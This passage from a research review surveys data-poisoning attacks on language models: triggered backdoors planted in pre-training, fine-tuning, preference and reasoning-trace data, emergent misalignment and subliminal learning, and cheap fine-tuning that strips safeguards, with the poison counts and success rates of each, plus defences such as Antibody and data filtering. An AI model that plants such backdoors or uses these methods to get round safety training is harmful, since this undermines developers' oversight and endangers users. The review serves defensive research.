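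Demonstrations worked much less well than statements, even though they closely resemble what the attacker wants to happen. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts after training on statements but only 3.2% after training on demonstrations. For the rare trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

The proposed explanation is that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which later training on clean conversations overwrites, while statements teach something more like a fact. Clean fine-tuning shows the agent how to use a terminal but never contradicts the fact. *Believe It or Not* (2025) offers some support. In its experiments, documents stating a false fact could make a model treat it as true even when a note labeled the documents untrustworthy.

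Two other studies found the reverse. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), documents with examples of a behaviour consistently changed models more than documents that only described it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught models a set of rules through synthetic documents, and the rules carried over less well when the documents contained descriptions instead of demonstrations.

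The format may matter more than whether the poisoned text states a behavior or demonstrates it. In the agent experiment, every demonstration was a chat in the wrong format, whereas Baines and colleagues put their demonstrations inside ordinary documents. The statements were also more varied, with 50 writing styles against 20 for the demonstrations. A fairer test would put demonstrations into ordinary prose with the same range of styles. A filter that looks only for chat transcripts would miss the more effective poison in the agent experiment.

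### Why the size trends conflict

The planted preference faded more in larger models, while the planted action grew stronger. Zhang and colleagues found a clear trend with model size only for repeating the prompt, which worked better in larger models. At least four differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

The two trends may differ because the planted behaviours differ. A preference between two companies has no trigger and competes with everything else in the training data about them. A larger model may draw on more of that other text once fine-tuning has trained it to give balanced answers. No other text competes with the malicious command, and larger models may be better at retaining a rare association. However, Zhang and colleagues also planted preferences and found no clear decline up to 7 billion parameters.

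Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text, so at the same poison rate the largest model saw 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. It still kept less of what was planted, so a shortage of poisoned tokens cannot explain the decline with model size. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens in their main experiment. The smallest model therefore got about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25, so model size and tokens per parameter changed together.

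A few of their additional runs allow a rough check. In these, the corpus grew with the model while the number of poisoned documents stayed at 50,000. All used statements and the rare trigger:

| Parameters | Pre-training tokens | At least one success in 32 tries, after all fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.8% |

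The steady rise with size is gone. The middle model even did better than it had in the main experiment, with a tenth of the poison. There was only one run at each size, and other runs varied so much that the middle figure could be a fluke. Still, the main experiment isn't enough to conclude that today's far larger models, which train on far more text, are more vulnerable.

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works makes it look stronger, but this did not create the trend with model size. Between the smallest and largest models, the single-try success rate rose about 70-fold, while the 32-try rate rose only sevenfold. Comparing the likelihood of two fixed answers, by contrast, can detect a slight preference that would rarely change what a model writes. The change of format between tests could also have caused some of the decline.

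Graf and colleagues fine-tuned only with SFT, on chat and safety data. In the agent experiment, half of the main SFT data taught terminal commands, a setting where the planted action could naturally appear. A larger model probably also learns more from the same fine-tuning data, which could weaken a preference that conflicts with the new training and strengthen an action that builds on it.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) found that fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards their pre-training behaviour when trained further, and that the tendency is stronger in larger models and those with more pre-training data. This fits the growing backdoor better than the fading preference. But the finding concerns behaviour learned from the whole corpus, and poison makes up a tiny part of a corpus, so it doesn't settle whether fine-tuning removes the effects of poisoning.

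### Lasting dispositions from ordinary text

Text without any trigger or malicious purpose can also have lasting effects. Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI systems to pre-training, and the effect outlasted SFT on about two million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs. The safety examples in fine-tuning mostly covered misuse, such as toxic requests, while the documents were about deception and the pursuit of power. Fine-tuning therefore did little to reinforce or correct what the model had learned from the documents, which fits the working rule above.

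The same study provides less evidence that an attacker could make a model misbehave in general. Before fine-tuning, documents about badly behaved AI systems raised the rate of unsafe choices from 45% to 51% on questions that matched the documents, but made no difference on other questions. After fine-tuning, the model trained on these documents chose unsafe actions less often than the model that was not. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. But they report lasting harm from some runs that added the documents late, so the timing probably matters. They trained each model only once and did not use RLVR.

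Baines and colleagues show that such dispositions can be fragile. Their models had to choose ships for trading voyages, either by following a fictional charter or by maximising profit. The researchers taught one model about the charter with 190 million tokens of mid-training, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%.

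The altered model still described the charter correctly and endorsed it in conversation, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change. Reinforcement learning also weakened the charter's influence more than SFT did. In a different model, mid-training raised charter-following by 34 points under SFT but by only 8 under reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

A defender who knows or suspects what an attacker has planted may need only a few contrary examples to counter it. This approach helps much less against an unknown backdoor. The charter had no trigger, so every relevant example could affect it directly.

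### An experiment to settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would plant a preference and a triggered action in the same models, so that size, corpus and fine-tuning were identical for both. If the preference still faded with model size while the action grew stronger, the kind of behaviour would have to be the cause. If both faded or both grew stronger, the earlier conflict must have come from the training or the tests.

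Each model size would need at least three runs, a corpus that grows with the model, and a fixed number of poisoned documents. A second set of runs, using the same corpus for every size, would show how much the token budget matters. The researchers would have to test both behaviours in the same chat format, measure single-try rates as well as likelihoods, and compare every result with an unpoisoned model. They could test the working rule by fine-tuning copies of each model with and without examples relevant to the planted behaviour.

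This is feasible at small sizes. Based on the training times Hu and colleagues report, three runs at each of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with a corpus that grows with the model, would take roughly 300 days on a single high-end processor, or about five days on 64 of them. The second set and the unpoisoned models would add to this, but the total would still be far less computation than training a commercial model requires.

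Small models can't show what happens at the scale of commercial ones, and none of the poisoning experiments above included a separate mid-training phase like the one in Olmo 3. To find out, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large pre-training runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones remain when the model is ready for release.

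## Poisoning the data used for fine-tuning

An attacker who corrupts fine-tuning data has less later training to survive than one who plants web pages, and the datasets are small enough for a few hundred examples to matter. But access is harder to get, because developers choose where their fine-tuning data comes from. In the attacks below, an honest developer trains on data that somebody else has corrupted. (People who fine-tune a model themselves in order to misuse it are a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

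### Who could corrupt the data

| Supplier | What they can change | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors and crowd workers | Prompts, example answers, comparisons | Getting hired, and producing enough examples |
| Users of a chatbot | Prompts and ratings | The developer decides which conversations to train on |
| Authors of public datasets | Everything in the dataset | Persuading developers to use it |
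| Whoever controls a teacher model | The answers it writes for another model to learn from | Getting control of the model or its instructions |

Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but Souly and colleagues note that the feasibility of this has been studied less than that of poisoning web data. The harmful-request portion of one public preference dataset from Anthropic has about 42,500 comparisons, and for each one the same annotator wrote the prompt and chose between the two answers. If a comparison takes five minutes, one person could produce 1% of these comparisons in about 35 hours, so the amount of work needn't be a barrier. The Olmo 3 team avoided this risk by using no human judges, but it then depended on the models that wrote the answers.

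Users have the most open route to poisoning fine-tuning data, because anyone can rate a chatbot's answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, warn that preference data is already difficult to check, and that automatically training on feedback from millions of users could make this worse. However, users normally can't write the answers that the model learns from.

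Publishing a dataset gives an attacker the most control and requires nobody's permission. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) lists six popular datasets of worked reasoning, each downloaded between 2,000 and 76,000 times a month. Many of those downloads probably never lead to a finished model, but a developer who uses such a dataset may train on all of it.

Almost all the evidence on these routes comes from researchers who poisoned their own data. It shows what an attacker with access could do, but gives little indication of how often attackers get that access.

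### Poisoned example answers

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration with T5, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it to classify texts as positive or negative, using about 500 examples from each of ten datasets. The poison was 100 negative texts that mentioned a certain film character and were labelled "positive". A model with 3 billion parameters then misclassified 92.8% of negative texts about the character in 13 tasks it had not trained on. When the poison consisted only of correctly labelled texts, which would pass a human check of the labels, the figure was still 55.6%.

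Larger models were more vulnerable to this attack. In a second experiment, where the poison made models produce broken output for any task that mentioned the trigger, larger models were less vulnerable. Scores fell by an average of 36.9 points in the smallest model and 25.0 in the largest.

Wan and colleagues also tried to filter out the poisoned examples by removing the training examples with the highest loss. Removing 6.3% of the training set caught half of the poisoned examples and cut the misclassification rate to 35.2%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.0%. These results came from measuring the loss after two passes through the data. After six passes, the model had learned the poisoned examples so well that catching half of them would have required removing 53.2% of the training set.

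Souly and colleagues tested how the amount of clean data affects such attacks. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot from Meta, on ordinary requests with helpful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests that contained a trigger and had harmful answers. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the poison count. They fitted a formula to the results, in which *S* is the success rate, *n* the size of the dataset and *k* the poison count:

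$$S = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

By this formula, a 50% success rate requires about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The difference, between three and four examples, is the same for any success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so the exact numbers matter less than the weak dependence on *n*.

The size of the gradient steps mattered more than the size of the dataset. When the team planted the English-to-German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, regardless of dataset size. With 1,000 examples in total, reducing the step size to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

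The order of the data mattered too. If all the poison came first, enough clean training afterwards removed the backdoor. If it all came last and the learning rate was falling, as it often does towards the end of training, the attack mostly failed. Poison worked best when it was spread evenly through the data. Developers usually shuffle their data, which spreads the poison without any effort from the attacker.

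A poisoning attack can have a high success rate without creating a backdoor. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) trained two models to sort security alerts, using data that included 100 malicious alerts from one user labeled "benign". Both models dismissed every malicious test alert from that user. But they scored only 82.7% on the ordinary test, where about 85% of the alerts were benign, so a model that dismissed everything would have done slightly better. Even without the poisoned data, one of the two models missed 71% of that user's malicious alerts. The experiment needed a count of missed malicious alerts from other users to show whether the poisoned models treated this user differently.

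### Flipped comparisons and the reward model

In RLHF, the model that learns to predict people's choices is called the reward model. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*, and its loss is low when the preferred answer *y*_c scores well above the rejected answer *y*_r:

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives a harmless answer a score of 1 and a harmful one −1. The loss is 0.13 if an honest annotator prefers the harmless answer, and 2.13 if a malicious annotator flips the comparison. The gradient with respect to the gap between the scores has a magnitude of 0.12 for the honest comparison and 0.88 for the flipped one, so the flipped comparison has about seven times as much influence on the gap during a training update. When flips occur only in prompts that contain a trigger, the reward model can lower its overall loss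 by reversing its preference whenever the trigger appears.

Rando and Tramèr poisoned the Anthropic dataset with a trigger. Without poisoning, a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the harmless answer higher in 73% of test pairs, whether or not the trigger was present. Flipping 212 of the comparisons (0.5%) cut this to 42.5% when the trigger was present, and flipping 5% cut it to 28.2%. Accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the poisoning.

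Corrupting the chatbot itself was harder. The backdoor appeared only when the attacker flipped at least 5% of the comparisons, or more than 2,000. In the reinforcement learning step, the chatbot writes its own answers to the attacker's prompts, so it has to produce a harmful answer before the corrupted reward model can reward it. The attack also assumes that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in this step and doesn't check their labels. Searching the data for harmful text would not help, because annotators are supposed to write harmful prompts so that the model can learn to refuse them. Having one person write the prompt and another compare the answers might help.

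Rando and Tramèr suggest that the poison rate matters more here than the number of poisoned examples. Two passes through data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, even though the model was trained on more poisoned prompts in total. This is weak evidence, since the second pass repeated the same prompts and also doubled the clean training. They did not vary the amount of clean data while holding the number of flipped comparisons fixed, which would separate the effect of rate from that of count.

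### Poison spread over several phases

The last section described how clean DPO switched off a backdoor from SFT. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* also tested what happens when both phases contain poison. The SFT data included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests, and the attacker replaced some of these with harmful answers to prompts containing a trigger. In the preference data, the attacker flipped comparisons with the same trigger. These are the results for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters:

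| Refusals poisoned in SFT | Comparisons flipped in DPO | Attack success rate after both phases |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

The study treats the last three rows as ways to divide a budget, but the percentages refer to different datasets. Half a percent of the refusals is about 22 examples, while half a percent of the comparisons would be over 200 if the team used the same part of the Anthropic dataset as Rando and Tramèr. So by poisoning a few answers in SFT, an attacker can avoid having to flip many comparisons later.

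When a reward model and reinforcement learning replaced DPO, poisoning either phase alone had almost no effect, even with 5% of the comparisons flipped. Poisoning both phases worked in the larger models, but not in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Rando and Tramèr, who reported the 5% threshold, had also included their poisoned data in SFT. They report that the attack also works with clean SFT data, but the newer results suggest that poisoning SFT may have contributed much of the effect.

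The study calls its main finding the "single-attacker illusion", meaning that each attack looks negligible when a defender tests one phase at a time. The strong combinations all used the same trigger in both phases, so they require a single attacker with access to both datasets, or several who agree on a trigger. The results therefore don't support the name's suggestion that strangers could help each other by accident. When the two phases had different triggers, each worked mostly independently, and a prompt containing both mostly set off the later one.

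In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the answers, so an attacker has no human comparisons to flip. The attacker could still target the prompts or the scoring program.

### Altered reasoning with correct answers

Many developers teach a model to reason by fine-tuning it on reasoning traces, the steps another model wrote out before its final answer. Chaudhari and colleagues altered 10 traces in a public dataset of 1,000. They didn't change the questions or the final answers, which were correct. The altered traces solved chemistry problems but also recommended a textbook that doesn't exist.

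After training on this dataset, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters recommended the book in 79% of its answers to questions about learning materials for chemistry, and never on other subjects. Other versions of the attack used the same method:

| Subject of the altered traces | Planted behaviour | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Recommending an invented chemistry textbook | 79% |
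| Chemistry | A false belief about a chemical concept | 43% |
| Chemistry | Recommending one company's privacy software | 69% |
| Chemistry | Exaggerating how anonymous such software makes people | 22% |
| Various programming tasks | Using a wrongly named software library in web-scraping code | 98% |

The last attack altered 200 of 20,000 traces. It is the most worrying, since an attacker could publish malicious software under the wrong name and wait for people to install it. False beliefs were harder to plant than recommendations, probably because they conflict with what the model learned in pre-training.

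Training on the poisoned dataset also improved the model's mathematics and science scores, by 10 to 15 percentage points in most tests. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that this gives developers a reason to adopt the dataset. The gains are measured against the model before any of this training, so they come from the 990 good traces rather than the poison, but they would still reassure a developer who looked only at the scores.

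Further fine-tuning on clean reasoning data barely affected the attack, which fell from 81% to 80%. In a smaller model, two passes of DPO on mathematics problems reduced it from 60% to 51% but hurt the model's mathematics performance more. This fits the working rule from the previous section, because mathematics has little to do with the planted recommendation.

Checking the final answers is useless here, and two other filters did poorly. A perplexity filter strict enough to remove 15% of the altered traces also removed 18% of the clean ones. The team also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate each trace for consistency, which caught 18% of the better-disguised traces at a threshold that rejected 14% of clean ones. They did not test a search for product names that recur across unrelated problems, which might catch the advertisements but probably not the false beliefs.

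### Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning

A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes starts to behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave hostile or dangerous answers about a fifth of the time. A contractor who submits careless or sabotaged training examples in one field could therefore cause the model to behave badly in unrelated ones.

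A trigger can conceal broad misbehaviour that should otherwise be easy to notice. Clarke and colleagues report that training a model on risky financial advice made it misbehave on all kinds of prompts. When they added a trigger to the bad advice and mixed in general instruction data, the model misbehaved only on prompts with the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues found a similar problem with a safety technique called inoculation prompting. A developer who has to train on examples of cheating adds an instruction that asks for cheating, in the hope that the model won't cheat without it. They trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples. Before training, 4.3% of the model's answers under such an instruction were misaligned. This rose to 6.7% when every training example showed cheating under the instruction, and to 15.7% when only 20% did and the rest were honest answers under a normal instruction. With this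 mix, the rate under the normal instruction barely changed, so the safety instruction had become an unintended trigger for misaligned answers.

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through data that has no visible connection to the trait. For instance, a teacher that likes owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on the lists starts to prefer owls. Filtering the data for content is unreliable because the lists contain nothing about owls. According to Clarke and colleagues, researchers have since transmitted backdoors and a tendency to cheat in the same way.

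The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model, which limits who is at risk. A company that trains its own base model on answers from a competitor's model is probably safe from this effect, though not from openly harmful content in the answers. A developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model on data from someone else's modified copy of that model is more exposed.

### Why neither the count nor the rate is enough

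Clarke and colleagues used subliminal learning for the experiment in the first section of this report, where clean number lists strengthened a German backdoor. They call this homeopathic learning. Their simple model of it makes the roles of the count and the rate clearer. It predicts the fraction *F* of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the trigger is present:

$$F = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

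Here *n*_p is the number of poisoned examples and *n*_c is the number of clean ones, while *q* measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger.

With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *F* is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3%, when there are 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises *F* to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, *q* is 0 and *F* stays at 3%. With only 500 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data could raise *F* above 25%.

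So the attacker needs both enough poison and enough contrast, and the experiments broadly support this. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones to learn the backdoor. In a training set fixed at 30,000 examples, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and disappeared when all or none were. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions stopped the backdoor completely. However, Google's Gemma-3-4b-it learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data, which the formula implies is impossible.

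Souly and colleagues' Llama datasets always contained equal numbers of poisoned examples with the trigger and refusals of harmful requests without it. Adding clean data, which consisted of ordinary requests, made little difference.

A developer who wants to dilute suspicious data should therefore consider what kind of data to add. More data of the same kind could strengthen a backdoor. Unrelated data may weaken it, but some of the effect remained when Clarke and colleagues replaced half of the clean lists with general instructions. Very heavy dilution did help once a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average. Researchers who describe such an attack should count the clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones separately from the rest.

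All these experiments used small models, and most used adapters instead of full fine-tuning. Nobody has yet shown homeopathic learning in a large model or in pre-training.

### Harm from acceptable examples

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning on data that contains nothing objectionable can produce harmful behaviour. One dataset had 1,000 questions and answers on topics such as breeding farm animals, where choosing by sex is normal. After training on it, four open-weight models gave discriminatory answers to 29% to 51% of questions about people, up from at most 3.4%. Models trained on advice to keep and share research data gave bad advice about app users' private data in 12% to 31% of answers.

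The damage was mostly limited to the subject of the poisoned examples, so general safety tests barely detected it. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help. Adding 50 good examples about users' privacy brought the privacy problem back to its original level, but a developer would have to know which subject was affected.

Bakman and colleagues had a language model write test questions that closely resembled the training questions, which makes the effect look more common than it probably is. Rewording the privacy questions weakened the effect but didn't remove it. They also found the effect using 391 harmless examples from Dolly, a real instruction dataset. These examples involve choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on them were more willing to say which group of job applicants to avoid than models trained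 on 391 random examples. Those examples would normally be a small part of the full dataset, so this doesn't show that training on all of Dolly causes the problem.

Nobody intended these models to turn out this way, so this was not an attack. The farming examples were used outside the context in which they made sense. But a malicious supplier could submit exactly the same examples, and nothing in them would reveal the supplier's intent. Intent matters for what happens next, because an attacker can study a defence and adapt to it, but a developer should run the same tests on the finished model in either case.

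The number lists behind the German backdoor did harm only as part of a mixture. A filter that judges each example by itself ignores the rest of the dataset, so it cannot tell when such lists are harmful. These filters are still useful against cruder poison.

One alternative is to fine-tune one copy of a model on the full mixture and another on the mixture without a particular supplier's data, then compare how they behave. This would account for the rest of the data, but it could still miss a backdoor whose trigger is not in the test prompts. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing anything that marks where an example came from, such as a template or a tag, before combining data from different sources. They haven't tested this as a defence, but when they removed the names from their number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine set-ups they tried.

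## Fine-tuning used to remove a model's safeguards

In safeguard removal, the attacker is the person doing the fine-tuning. They want a model that helps with requests it would otherwise refuse, such as writing malware or planning a fraud.

The attack takes very little data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chatbots on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. One was Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, and the other was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through a paid service. The researchers then tried 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst score:

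| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting figure for the same model can differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

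Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 10 examples cost less than $0.20. For Llama, it took five gradient steps.

The last two rows use Alpaca and Dolly, popular collections of everyday requests with helpful answers, so a customer could weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to or noticing. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also found that harmless data could compromise safety training, though the fine-tuning attacks they tested worked much better on some models than on others.

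### Why a little training is enough

A model learns to refuse late in its training and from relatively little data, and this doesn't erase the knowledge it gained in pre-training.

Refusals can also be shallow. Split a harmful answer to a prompt *x* into its opening words *a* and the rest *b*. The probability of the whole answer is

$$p(a, b \mid x) = p(a \mid x)\; p(b \mid x, a)$$

According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer. It makes a compliant opening less likely but mostly leaves unchanged the probability of the rest of the answer given that opening. Suppose training cuts the probability of a compliant opening from 0.5 to 0.001, while the probability of the rest stays at 0.2. The whole answer becomes 500 times less likely, but an attacker can recover it by restoring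 only the opening.

Measurements in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fit this account. In five models, the probability that an answer would open with a refusal fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning to between 0.03 and 0.07 afterwards.

Qi and colleagues offer two possible reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens a model's safeguards, though less than harmful data does. The model may forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful may work against refusing. The second reason seems plausible if refusals depend mostly on the first few words of a response, because almost every answer in an ordinary instruction dataset begins by complying.

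### Open weights and fine-tuning services

Defenders have very different options depending on whether the attacker downloads an open-weight model or pays a company to fine-tune one on its own servers:

| | Open weights | Fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Only the attacker sees it | The provider can screen it |
| Training method and length | The attacker chooses | The provider sets the limits |
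| Filters on requests and answers | The attacker can switch them off | The provider can keep them on |
| Tests of the finished model | Nobody can require them | The provider can run them before giving access |
| After a problem comes to light | Copies stay in circulation | The provider can withdraw the model |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the last difference. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users excessively. The company could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

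A service provider has real advantages, but they don't stop every attack. OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded in 2023. Three standard moderation tools flagged between 17% and 27% of the harmful answers, while GPT-4 flagged every example, so better screening was already possible. Attackers can also disguise harmful data to evade screening, as Akram, Yenugu and colleagues warn in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026). Screening for harmful content also can't prevent the damage that fine-tuning on harmless data does to a model's safeguards.

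Testing the finished model should catch damage of either kind, unless the attacker has hidden it behind a trigger (a backdoor). Qi and colleagues made a backdoored version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of the plain test requests but 63.3% of those containing the trigger.

### Defences before, during and after fine-tuning

Before releasing a model or offering it for fine-tuning, a developer can try to make its refusals harder to remove. This is the only kind of defence that also works for open-weight models, since the developer can't control what happens to them after release.

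A service provider can mix its own safety examples into the customer's data during fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples, the share of worst-scoring answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. For the Alpaca dataset, 1,000 safety examples reduced that share only from 31.8% to 22.1%. Both shares were still far higher than the original model's.

After fine-tuning, the provider can try to repair the model, for instance by removing the weights most responsible for harmful answers. Akram and colleagues point out that the provider may not know which examples caused the damage or whether the customer will fine-tune the same model again. Li and colleagues found that a defence designed for one of these phases rarely protected against attacks from another.

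### How Antibody works

*Antibody*, by Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), combines a defence applied before fine-tuning with one applied during it. It is meant for service providers whose customers may upload harmful examples mixed in with ordinary ones.

The provider first trains the model to refuse, while also making harmful training less effective. Let *L*_harm be the loss on harmful requests followed by compliant answers, which is what an attacker's training lowers. The method measures how far this loss could fall if the parameters moved by at most a small distance ρ:

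$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\lVert \phi-\theta\rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

For a small ρ, this is roughly ρ times the length of the harmful gradient. Lowering *L*_sharp therefore moves the model's parameters to a region where the harmful loss is high but nearly flat, so each harmful example produces only a small gradient.

The provider also simulates one step of harmful training and teaches the model to refuse even after that step. This matters because the second half of the method relies on the model's own tendency to refuse.

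When a customer's data arrives, the provider gives each example a weight in its batch. The score *r* compares the probability of the customer's answer *y* with that of a generic refusal, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how much the weights differ. Suppose τ is 1 and a batch contains three ordinary examples with a score of 1 each and a harmful one with a score of −2. The harmful example gets a weight of 1.6% instead of the usual 25%, and each ordinary example gets 32.8%.

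Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 training examples, of which 200 were harmful and the rest were school mathematics problems. A moderation model then judged the answers to 699 malicious prompts:

| Version | Harmful answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Flat harmful loss | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| The same, plus weighting | 4.4% | 13.8% |
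| The same, plus refusals after a simulated attack | 1.2% | 15.1% |

Across four kinds of customer data, the full method cut the average share of harmful answers from 33.6% to 7.0%. It did worst when the customer's data consisted of general instructions, with 24.2% of answers still harmful, compared with 11.4% under an older defence called Lisa. This may be partly because the team ran 100 passes over that dataset instead of 20.

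The weights in a batch always add up to 1, so they can't protect the model if every example is harmful. The tests that varied the share of harmful examples never went above 25%. A provider would still need to screen for datasets that are mostly harmful, though these should be the easiest to spot.

A rival method, *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), acts only during fine-tuning. Attention heads, which control how much each token draws on the others, often focus on a single token, usually the first. *Surgery* penalises heads whose focus on one token is stronger for harmful answers than for refusals. It cut the average share of harmful answers from 23.1% to 8.4%, with little extra computation. Gradient steps ten times larger raised the share to 23.3%, but they also ruined the model's ability to do mathematics, and a service provider can refuse to allow them.

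### Why protections wear off

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep training it for as long as they like. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested how this affects the protections that developers add before release. They applied six defences to four open-weight models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, at three step sizes. In all 72 runs on defended models, the model was more harmful after fine-tuning than at release.

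The average increase was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is stronger evidence than the headline result alone, since the smallest increase was only 0.022. For Llama-3.1 at the largest step size, the six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model, so the defences made almost no difference.

Zloczower and colleagues examined 15 defences and found that each prepares the model for only a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a few simulated training steps. Longer training moves the model beyond those conditions, and nothing enforces the protection after release. Antibody, which they didn't test, has a similar limit because it searches for a lower harmful loss only within a distance ρ of the current weights. Its weighting scheme also can't protect open-weight models, because an attacker would leave it out.

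Some defences try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. One of these, CTRAP, didn't do so reliably. On the Zephyr model, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

The one clear exception to the erosion was a defence called VAA, which kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. However, the defended model's ability score at release was 0.425, compared with 0.664 without the defence. Each combination was run only once, and the attack lasted only three passes, so VAA might fail with more.

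### Removing dangerous knowledge from pre-training data

Getting a model to begin its answers by complying again helps an attacker much less if the model never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text related to biological threats and some without.

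The filter first flagged the roughly 8% of pre-training documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. A small language model could then check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the corpus. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation for training. The strictest version skipped the model's check and discarded every flagged document.

The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about biological threats, falling to chance level in one test format, but about as well on unrelated subjects. They substantially resisted fine-tuning on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after pre-training, typically failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

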